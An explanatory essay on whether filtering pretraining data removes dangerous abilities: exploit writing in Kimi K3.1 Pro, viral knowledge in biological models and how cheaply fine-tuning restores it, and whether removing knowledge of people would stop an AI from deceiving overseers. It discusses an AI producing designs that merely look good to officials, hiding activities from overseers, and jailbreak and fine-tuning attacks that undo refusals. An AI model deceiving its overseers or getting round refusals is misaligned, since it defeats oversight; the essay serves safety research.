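When Moonshot published its figures, nobody outside the company had verified them. Outsiders have since used the released weights to test the model. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran its own cybersecurity tests and found it the strongest open-weight model, and that it refused no questions on safety grounds. Any protection therefore came mostly from the removal of knowledge.

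The comparison between 81.0% and 90.5% remains beyond checking. That would take the version trained without the removal, and Moonshot did not release it.

Other benchmarks give some sign that a model's skill at writing exploits can differ from its skill at programming. The next table shows scores from Moonshot's comparison of its model with three closed models, as ITHome reproduces it. The first two tests cover general coding and the last two cover exploits.

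| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 83.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches or beats the three closed models on coding but trails all of them on exploits, and it scores half as much as GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym. This suggests that exploit writing takes more than programming skill.

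The removal probably accounts for only part of the gap. NIST, the American standards institute, reported that British and American government testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi models were therefore weaker at hacking before this removal, perhaps because other developers train on more security tasks. The scores are also not fully comparable because, as Maier points out, Moonshot took its rivals' results from a mix of public leaderboards, the rivals' own documents and its own runs.

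### A standard that moves

Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On the company's own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the unrestricted version would have scored above it.

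Under this standard, the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever a closed model improves. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Removal that lowers a model's score by a few points might lengthen that delay by some weeks or months. The extra time would help people who have to fix their software, but O'Brien and colleagues had a much larger goal for biology, which was a model that lacked the knowledge altogether.

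An attacker can also try to retrain the model on the material that was removed. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets users modify and fine-tune the model. But the model is so large that hardly any individual could run it at home, let alone train it. By ITHome's figures, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. A state or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware needed. Any model of 2.8 trillion parameters has this protection, filtered or not, and the protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper.

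Defenders lose the most when a removal works. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. But to tell whether a flaw is serious, an organisation has to work out whether somebody could exploit it, and Moonshot tried to reduce the model's skill at this. Someone who accepts Moonshot's argument for open models therefore has a reason to be glad that the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal.

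### Sorting sequences by species

The boundary is much clearer in the training data of models that learn from biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. It learns which chains occur in nature, so it can estimate the effect of a mutation. If the model assigns the changed chain a much lower probability than the original, the mutation probably damages the protein. Genome models do the same with the four letters of DNA. Both kinds of model help people design drugs and vaccines, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

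Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viral sequences by label, without a blocklist, a classifier or experts to read documents. Nearly everything this deletes is a viral sequence, whereas probably only a small share of the web text that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out was about dangerous biology.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants but not bacteria. ESM3-open, a protein model, was likewise trained without a large set of viral proteins. Their developers found that both exclusions had the intended effect. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, and ESM3-open became much worse at this for viral proteins but changed little on other proteins.

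In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how long that lack of knowledge lasts. They ran their set of tests, BioRiskEval, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The tests measure how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses found in people, ranks mutations by their effect, and predicts the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

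They first fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species) and tested it on the species they had held back. They did this for papillomaviruses and for herpes viruses. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 processor-hours, the model predicted the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its own pretraining data. A model can thus relearn a removed virus from related species, much as it can relearn a removed fact from paraphrases, so removing one species achieves little if its relatives remain available.

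The effect weakened with evolutionary distance. Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the next larger group. For papillomaviruses, 1,000 training steps improved the measure by about 20%, still short of its level on harmless sequences. For herpesviruses, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Fine-tuning also restored some ability to rank mutations. The measure is a correlation, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps (28.9 processor-hours), close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, so the unfiltered model was not very good at the task either.

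Wei and colleagues also got nearly the same score, 0.159, without any fine-tuning. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to Evo 2's activations, using a few thousand mutations whose effects were known from experiments. They concluded that the model already contained useful knowledge despite the filter. But with the same procedure, Evo 2 scored only 52.8% higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genetic sequences. Llama must therefore have scored about 0.10, roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score. Evo 2 had a larger lead on the virulence test, 77%, with a correlation of 0.46 at the best layer. The researchers fitted that probe on 37 influenza strains and tested it on 332 others.

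Wei and colleagues do not conclude that filtering is useless. They tested one model, had virulence data only for influenza A, and describe the restored abilities as modest and hard to exploit. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the filter had removed.

### The price of putting viral proteins back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, compares ESM-2 models trained from scratch with and without filters, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the database entries. Wider filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and then from all viruses. The widest removed 4.8%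 of the entries because it also excluded proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. These proteins aren't labeled as viral, so the researchers had to find them by comparing sequences.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. Below 650 million parameters, the filter made no reliable difference on this test. On other proteins, the two models gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. Rathi and Radford had also found that filtering medical text has a larger effect on larger models.

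Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the drop in how well the largest model without viral proteins predicted viral sequences. The same filter hardly changed how the model ranked mutations in the family that includes influenza, where its correlation fell by 0.018 over nine sets of experiments. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and in general the filter reduced performance most on the families they had learned best. A developer who saw only the average would wrongly think the model had lost a little ability on every virus.

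The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld, and counted the operations each needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives these counts for predicting viral sequences, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). The costs use the researchers' rate of $4 per hour for an H100 processor.

| Parameters | Arithmetic to recover, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
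|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

These figures are for the slowest group to return, mainly viruses that infect bacteria and viruses without a classification. The groups that matter most for safety returned sooner. In the 650-million-parameter model, proteins from the viruses the researchers list as pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, which cost about $4 to $6. Proteins from influenza A and other human viruses took at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about $2.

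The cost of recovery rises with model size. The largest model has 20 times as many parameters as the one with 150 million, and recovery cost 32 to 83 times as much. The researchers suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. But biological models are usually far smaller than chatbots, and each of these sizes was trained only once, so there is little basis for extrapolating.

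The largest filtered model regained some of the ability even without viral data. The researchers fine-tuned it only on measured mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, and this closed 63% of its gap on viral mutations to the original unfiltered model. On a separate collection of viral experiments, it closed 33%. An unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead. General knowledge of proteins therefore contributes to the ability, much as general programming knowledge does for exploits, though here the missing sequences still made a difference.

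The researchers conclude that the models became good at predicting a family of viruses only by training on that family, and that other families were a poor substitute. If so, controlling access to a group's sequences could keep people from training a model to predict those viruses, even after its weights are public. Other researchers have proposed such controls for the most dangerous pathogens, and the weak transfer between genera in Evo 2 supports them. Most of the relevant data is already public, but controls could still cover unpublished sequences, such as those from experiments that alter a virus.

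### Keeping a hazardous subject in a removable part

Developers can use labels to identify which virus a protein came from, but not whether the person asking about it is a vaccine designer. Predicting what a mutation does to a viral protein helps people anticipate new variants and also create them, so an effective filter removes the ability for both uses. Filtering out exploit writing has the same problem. Developers can keep two models, one trained on the hazardous subject and one not, but training a large model twice is expensive.

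Modular pretraining aims to get both from one training run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability*, the researchers describe it as localising the hazardous knowledge in a small subset of the parameters, which the developer can delete before release. The technique grew out of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ordinary pretraining lets every document adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments according to what the document is about. In the simplest arrangement, with η again for the step size and g for the gradient, the rules are

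shared weights: new weights = old weights − η × g(ordinary text)

module weights: new weights = old weights − η × g(hazardous text)

When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared weights stay fixed and only the module changes. The model still uses the shared weights to process ordinary grammar, so what is specific to virology collects in the module. Deleting the module afterwards should leave a model similar to one trained on filtered text. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested a version of this method on Wikipedia's biology articles.

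Ethan Roland, Cloud and colleagues extended the idea in *Modular pretraining enables access control* (2026). They tested language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger models lost more of the unwanted ability, as others had found with filtering.

Modules save more training as the number of subjects grows. A developer with separate modules for virology, toxicology, nuclear physics and exploits could switch each on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run. A registered vaccine laboratory could use the model with virology and without exploits. With filtering, the developer would have to train 16 models, or continue training copies on the missing text for each kind of customer. Moonshot trained two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro to find out what the model lost through its removal process. With a security module, it could have offered the fuller version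 to vetted defenders through its own service and published the other.

Modules reduce what legitimate users lose when knowledge is removed, but a developer still has to sort the training text and can only route what a classifier or label identifies. Viral sequences can be identified by looking them up. Exploits are harder to separate, because the shared weights would still learn from every debugging tutorial and account of how memory works. If general programming knowledge explains most of what Kimi K3.1 Pro kept, a model without its security module would keep it too.

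The arrangement also depends on the developer keeping the module private. Publishing the whole model releases the hazardous knowledge with it, and publishing only the shared weights still gives attackers a model they can fine-tune, as with any filtered model.

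## The view that knowledge of people has no literature to remove

Viral proteins are labeled by species and virology papers are indexed by subject, so a developer who wants to withhold them can find them. Some AI safety researchers would like advanced AI systems to know less about people. They worry more about deception than weapons, and a system that knows little about how humans think would have trouble fooling them. But most of what people write is about people or tries to persuade them of something, so a developer who left all of it out would have very little text to train on.

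### Why anyone would want an AI that knows little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. At the time, Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that has learned to predict or imitate what people want, approve of or do. Much safety research depends on such models because it tries to teach a system human values from what people say and choose.

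One of their reasons is that a system's work is harder to judge if the system knows about people. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its transit network, and officials test the system on imaginary cities before trusting it with the real one. The officials can only judge whether the designs look good to them. If the system knows about transport and nothing about officials, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows what officials like to see, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student prepared by studying past papers.

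Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Let a fifth of the system's designs be good, and let officials approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then

P(good | approved) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If the system learns enough about officials to get 60% of its bad designs approved, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.27. The system's designs are no worse than before, but an approved design is now barely more likely to be good than one picked at random.

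Kumar and Garrabrant also expect people to make mistakes in building the first advanced systems, and they think these mistakes are worse in a system that knows people well. For example, a goal with the wrong sign would make the system work against what its designers intended. This does little damage if the goal is solving puzzles, but a great deal if the goal is an accurate description of what people value. A system can also hide its activities better if it can predict what its overseers will miss. Two further reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that modelling beings that pursue goals increases, but only slightly, the risk that parts of the system will pursue goals of their own.

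According to the essay, "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". One critic replied with the example of a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The critic argued that nobody would tell the data scientist to stop on the grounds that the model is too close to one that commits the perfect crime.

Garrabrant later explained that he meant closeness from the point of view of someone inspecting the system. He thought an inspector might, with enough work, learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had almost no hope that an inspector could tell whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. The police example doesn't bear on this version of the claim, because anyone can read a simple statistical model in full.

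### What oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Garrabrant gave this explanation in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the conversation as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah agreed that a system for physics is further from manipulation than one for sales, and he was happy to see developers steer towards physics and engineering. His main objection was that a developer who avoids human models also has to give up much of human oversight.

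Developers can train a system on its results or on how it reached them. A simulation can check whether a bridge design holds up, and the system learns almost nothing about people from the outcome. When reviewers judge the reasoning, they reward arguments they find clear and steps they recognise, so the system learns what reviewers are like. But without such judgements nobody has shaped how the system reasons, and it may reach good results by a process its developers would have rejected. Shah thought overseeing the reasoning could make systems much safer, which would be worth the knowledge of people that comes with it.

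Before the conversation, he had not appreciated how much a system would learn about people from feedback on its reasoning. He guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales or marketing system only 1% more. The task therefore matters more than the source of the feedback, unless the task has little to do with people.

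The remaining disagreement was mostly about how well oversight will work. Shah was fairly optimistic, so he preferred to improve it. Garrabrant was pessimistic. He argued that AI with human models and AI without them carry different kinds of risk, and that hardly anyone was studying AI without them, though he did not claim it would be safer. Shah also pointed out that an AI's ignorance of people may not last. A system with its own goals and far more capability than humans would have reason to learn about the people around it, and could probably do so quickly.

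Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list several difficulties. When people write down a goal, they usually leave out something they care about. The common remedy is to let the system work out what they meant, which requires a model of people. Some jobs may require a system to think much as people do. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

Another critic of the essay put the problem in terms of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours a system might choose, so picking the right one out of a million takes about 20 bits. A system with enough bits to be useful across many tasks already knows a great deal about people, whether or not anyone set out to teach it.

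### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, turned the idea into a proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in these subjects, and uses tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. A system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

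Hubinger doesn't think ignorance of people would be enough to make the model safe. He expects that the best possible STEM AI would probably have aims that put it at odds with humans, and the hope is that training stops before producing such aims. Keeping the model focused on science is not a complete solution either, because a model that thinks only about science could still build another model that thinks about other things.

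The proposal would also give up most of what people now use AI for. Hubinger thinks the remaining uses could still be very valuable, since a system that solved problems like protein folding might cure major illnesses. He is more concerned that a STEM AI, unlike the systems in his ten other proposals, could not help make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about humans. The technology it produced might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer, unless researchers concentrated on applications such as emulating a human brain, and he isn't sure that would help.

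Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already work without understanding people. Shah doubted that this approach would extend to scientific reasoning in general, because learning to reason from humans seemed so much easier than discovering reasoning by something like evolution. Kumar and Garrabrant had remarked that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video from humans. Language models are trained on text from humans, so a developer who wanted one to know little about people would have to find the information about people in that text and remove it.

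### Where web text teaches about people

Some knowledge of people does have a literature. Psychologists publish in journals, many of them indexed, and a developer could collect textbooks on persuasion and manuals on negotiation and military strategy. But ordinary writing also shows the behaviour these works describe. A one-star hotel review shows what makes a guest feel cheated, and the manager's reply shows how a business apologises without admitting fault. News reports give politicians' stated reasons for resigning alongside other people's guesses at the real ones. Many people on forums ask whether a partner is lying, and in much everyday email one person is trying to get another to do something.

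Pretraining rewards a model for learning how people behave. In a novel, a sentence might begin "She said she wasn't angry, and then she slammed the". A model that has learned that people deny being angry while acting angrily will give "door" a higher probability and receive a lower penalty. The novel never states this rule, but the model can learn it because thousands of other stories, memoirs and complaints follow the same pattern.

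Technical writing also has an author and an intended reader. The instructions for free software may ask people to search earlier bug reports before filing a new one, which only makes sense if many of them don't. A patent lawyer describes an invention as broadly as the examiner is likely to allow, and a scientist puts the most impressive result in the abstract.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured what web text consists of. They took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. They used a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to sort a sample of 100,000 pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it about 93% of the time on topic and 92% on format. The table gives the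 six largest formats and topics, followed by two technical formats and two technical topics for comparison.

| Format | Share of text | Topic | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | Entertainment | 8.1% |
| Product page | 11.5% | Politics | 7.9% |
| News article | 9.0% | Finance and business | 7.5% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | Sports and fitness | 7.3% |
| Content listing | 7.9% | Health | 6.5% |
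| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | Home and hobbies | 5.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | Science and technology | 4.1% |
| Documentation | 0.6% | Software development | about 2% |

These shares are counts, subject to the classifier's errors. It is an inference that a personal blog teaches a model about people, and that it teaches more than a page of search results does. Wettig and colleagues wanted to improve models' scores by mixing kinds of text in better proportions, and they did not measure what a model learns about people from each kind.

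Their list of topics has no category for psychology or virology, but that proves little by itself, because they merged less common topics into larger ones. Virology would fall almost entirely under health or science, while knowledge of people is spread more widely. By their definitions, mental health belongs to health, relationships to social life, marketing and staff management to finance and business, philosophy to literature, campaigning to politics, and celebrities and humour to entertainment. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of people by topic would have to go through at least these six categories.

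Topic and format are also nearly unrelated. Wettig and colleagues measured their overlap on a scale from 0, where a page's topic gives no information about its format, to 1, where the topic determines the format, and got about 0.10. People write personal blogs about cars and computers as well as about their marriages, so removing a topic leaves much the same mix of formats in the remaining text.

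They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and tested them on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as how someone will feel after an argument. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The most obviously relevant category of text, social life, covers family, friends, relationships and community. It made up 4.8% of the original text, and the model trained on the original text scored 49.9%. In a mixture designed to raise scores on academic questions, the category fell to 0.1%, but the score fell only to 48.8%. In a mixture designed for a different test, the category rose to 6.1%, and the score was lower still, at 47.6%.

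This fits the view that a model learns about people from nearly everything, but it is weak evidence. Other topics also changed, and politics grew from 7.9% to 9.6% in the mixture that had almost no text about social life. The models were small, and none did well. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their documents, and their models' scores on specialist biology questions fell to chance.

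### Running the filter with people as the target

*Deep Ignorance* uses a two-stage pipeline in which a document with two blocklisted terms goes to a classifier. To adapt this pipeline to remove knowledge of people, a developer would have to choose terms for the blocklist, and the choice would depend on how broadly they defined that knowledge.

A narrow blocklist might contain "cognitive dissonance", "compliance technique", "reciprocity norm" and "foot-in-the-door", the psychologists' name for asking a small favour before a large one. These terms should pass O'Brien and colleagues' 40% test for terms concentrated in the target papers, because few people outside psychology and marketing use them. The list would flag research papers, textbooks and some business blogs. Academic writing on all subjects makes up 2.7% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues measured, so academic psychology must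 make up much less. Even counting popular books and blogs, the list would probably flag a few per cent of the text. It would not flag the hotel review, the novel or the forum post about a lying partner.

A blocklist for knowledge of people as a whole would need words like "wanted", "afraid", "promised", "pretended" and "trust". Most of these would presumably fail the 40% test, since novelists and forum users need them as much as psychologists do. Suppose the developer drops the test, and that on average one word in a hundred is on the list. A page of 400 words then contains four listed words on average, and if they occur independently, the chance that it contains fewer than two is

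P(0 or 1 listed words) = e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4) = 0.09

The blocklist flags the other 91% of such pages. The rate of one in a hundred is a guess, and listed words come in clusters, so a page of computer code might have none and a love letter might have dozens. Adding "I", "you" and "she" to the list would increase the share of pages flagged.

The labels from *Organize the Web* allow a rough check without guessing how often words occur. The next table shows how much text a developer would remove under five definitions of the target.

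| What the developer removes | Share of web text | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Academic psychology | under 2.7% | upper limit, from all academic writing |
| Pages about family, friends, relationships and community | 4.8% | count |
| Formats in which people mostly write about themselves, other people or their opinions | 55% | sum of nine counts; the choice of formats is a judgement |
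| The same, and pages that sell or promote something | 74% | sum of thirteen counts; the choice of formats is a judgement |
| Everything except technical topics in the remaining formats | about 96% | estimate |

The nine formats behind the 55% are personal blogs, news articles, comment sections, nonfiction writing, transcripts of speech, creative writing, user reviews, personal "about" pages and question-and-answer forums. The 74% adds product pages, advertisements, organisations' announcements and their "about" pages. For the last row, the formats still left make up 26.3% of the text, and six technical topics (science and technology, software, software development, hardware, industry and transport) make up about 15.5%. If topic and format were independent, the text that belonged to both groups would be

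0.263 × 0.155 = 0.041

or about 4% of the total. The real figure must be somewhat higher, because documentation goes with software and academic writing goes with science. Even if it were twice as high, the developer would be discarding more than nine-tenths of the text.

The classifier would let few of the flagged pages back in. It would need examples of writing from which a model learns nothing about people, and there is no obvious collection of such writing. Recognising the target takes little compute, as Wettig and colleagues showed by labelling 200 billion tokens with a model of 140 million parameters. Nearly everything this blocklist flagged would contain the target, unlike the pages flagged by the biology blocklist, which were nearly all harmless.

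O'Brien and colleagues had to train on their remaining text only slightly more than once. A developer left with 4% of the text would have to go through it about 24 times to do the same amount of training. About 8 billion of the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues labelled would remain, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion. A company could start with a larger crawl and add more code and scientific papers, as OpenAI did with the text for its open models. It would then have more text left, but still only a narrow range of writing.

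### What the remaining text would still show

The remainder would include proofs, code, biological sequences and tables of measurements, which carry much less information about people than a novel does. Code probably carries the most, because programmers write comments to each other and build assumptions about users into their programs. A programmer makes a login page lock after five wrong passwords because they expect somebody to try guessing them. An online shop may have a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads, because its programmer understood that people buy faster when they think time is short.

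Mathematicians write "clearly" where they expect the reader to agree, and "the reader may check" where they don't want to write out the steps. Proofs in a formal language that a computer can check leave out such phrases, but their authors still choose the names and decide which results are worth proving. Protein sequences aren't written by anyone in this sense, but databases contain far more sequences from human viruses than from most other viruses because people study what makes them ill. Measurements also reflect the people who took them or answered the questions. For example, in censuses where many people don't know their exact age, too many report one ending in 0 or 5.

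No one knows how much a model could learn from such traces. GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases on English web pages, which suggests that a model can learn from scattered fragments. But those phrases were direct examples of French, while a countdown timer is only indirect evidence about impatience. A model trained on the remainder alone would probably know far less about people than any current chatbot, so it may well be possible to make a model ignorant of people. Doing so would mean removing almost all the text from which models learn ordinary language, and the model would then be unable to understand what users ask for.

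A model trained without knowledge of people would also start learning about people as soon as they used it. Someone who wants a filtered model to work with virology has to find a paper and put it in the prompt. But every request a user types is a small sample of the missing knowledge of people, and so are the human judgements developers use to turn a model into an assistant. This is close to Shah's point about oversight, although the model loses information in a prompt when the conversation ends, unless the developer later trains on it.

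### Manipulation technique as a narrower target

A defender of filtering can reply that the worry is manipulation rather than knowledge of people in general, and that manipulation has its own literature, including interrogation manuals, guides to high-pressure selling, scripts for telephone fraud and collections of phishing emails that security companies keep for training. These texts have recognisable terms and places of publication, and experts in fraud or consumer protection could label them. They must also be a tiny share of all text. A developer could gather them, train a classifier on them and delete the text it flagged without making the model worse at mathematics or French.

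This reply is right about gathering and recognition. Deletion would do some damage to related knowledge, because police officers, banks and therapists write about manipulation to stop it, often with the same examples as the manuals. Removing their documents too would make a model worse at warning a user about a scam, just as unlearning dangerous biology damaged knowledge of ordinary virology.

The larger difficulty is that the model could still learn a persuasion technique without the manual that describes it. For the foot-in-the-door technique, the manual supplies the name, the experiments that established it and perhaps a script. Without the manual, a model might be unable to name the technique or say how well it worked in a trial, but it could still have learned the underlying pattern from other writing. If someone asked it for a letter to a reluctant donor, it might use the technique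 without naming it.

A multiple-choice exam on the manuals would probably miss this. The questions would ask for names and findings, the filtered model would do badly, and the developer might conclude that the filter had worked. A better test would compare how often the filtered model and an unfiltered one succeed in persuading people of something. If the missing manuals behave like the missing Rust code, a model with a good general understanding of people would need very few of them to recover what it had lost.

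Filtering is most likely to work on the particular facts and long procedures used in manipulation, because these resemble hazard knowledge. A script for a refund scam may depend on how a certain bank checks a caller's identity, and a model can't work that out from novels. A fraud that lasts for months may follow a sequence of steps that criminals found by trial and error. Removing documents that contain these details would deprive a would-be fraudster of specific help, though a bank can also make the script useless by changing its checks. The model could still predict what a frightened customer wants to hear, which it could have learned from many other texts.

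## Can filters remove attitudes, harmful behaviour or talk about AI?

Deleting fraud manuals removes particular scripts, but it may do little about a model's willingness to deceive. Researchers have tested filters on similar targets, mainly abusive text and writing about AI. A program can recognise much of this text, because insults and stories about rogue computers use distinctive words and some appear on dedicated websites. But the developer wants to change how the model behaves, and a model can learn behaviour from many kinds of writing.

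### Training on nothing but safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness, with 0 for the safest, and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of the pages. They then trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, the models almost never complied with harmful requests, whatever text they had been pretrained on. To test how durable the refusals were, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

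| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0, and rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| As above, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| As above, with moral education added | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests more often than the one trained on everything. All the improvement came from adding text. A language model rewrote pages to explain the harmful material instead of repeating it. A page offering a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons, and then articles on the ethics of the same subjects.

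Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship." They think the model trained on safe pages did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned to respond to them. The rise was only five points, though, and the model had also seen a narrower range of text, which may have weakened it in other ways. The later steps are larger, but each builds on the previous ones, so the table doesn't show how much moral education would achieve alone.

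### Learning abuse in order to avoid it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added abusive text. They pretrained models of about one billion parameters on a cleaned collection of web pages, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

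One of these was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model writes. Another was preference training, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
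|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and shrank beyond that.

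Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The average prediction penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean one. Weak steering, the fairer comparison, raised the 4chan model's penalty only to 2.65. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model on ToxiGen, but more toxic on a second set of prompts.

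The researchers' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has activations, so their directions overlap. The entanglement of concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless subject. Pushing the model 5 units away from toxicity would then also push it 4 units away from the harmless subject. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a rarely seen feature was the most entangled, and that its entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering out most abusive text leaves a model with a blurred concept of abuse, which is harder to suppress without side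 effects.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated method for finding jailbreak prompts succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of requests against both models.

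### Facts and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these results with their own, since their biology filter had made models safer. They took two finished models from Maini and colleagues, a baseline and one they describe as filtered for toxic and harmful text, and attacked both. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how useful its answers were.

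| Attack | Baseline | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when it was not under attack. A prompt with examples of compliant answers to harmful requests worked better on it than on the baseline, and fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful answers made both models about equally harmful. In biology, by contrast, the filtered models resisted both kinds of attack better than the unfiltered one.

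The comparison tests Maini and colleagues' whole recipe rather than filtering alone, because the file name of the "filtered" model indicates that its training also included their rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

They explain the contrast by proposing that filtering works against knowledge, which requires precise information, but not against propensities, which don't. On this view, filtering out virology can leave a model ignorant of the subject, but a model may need to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

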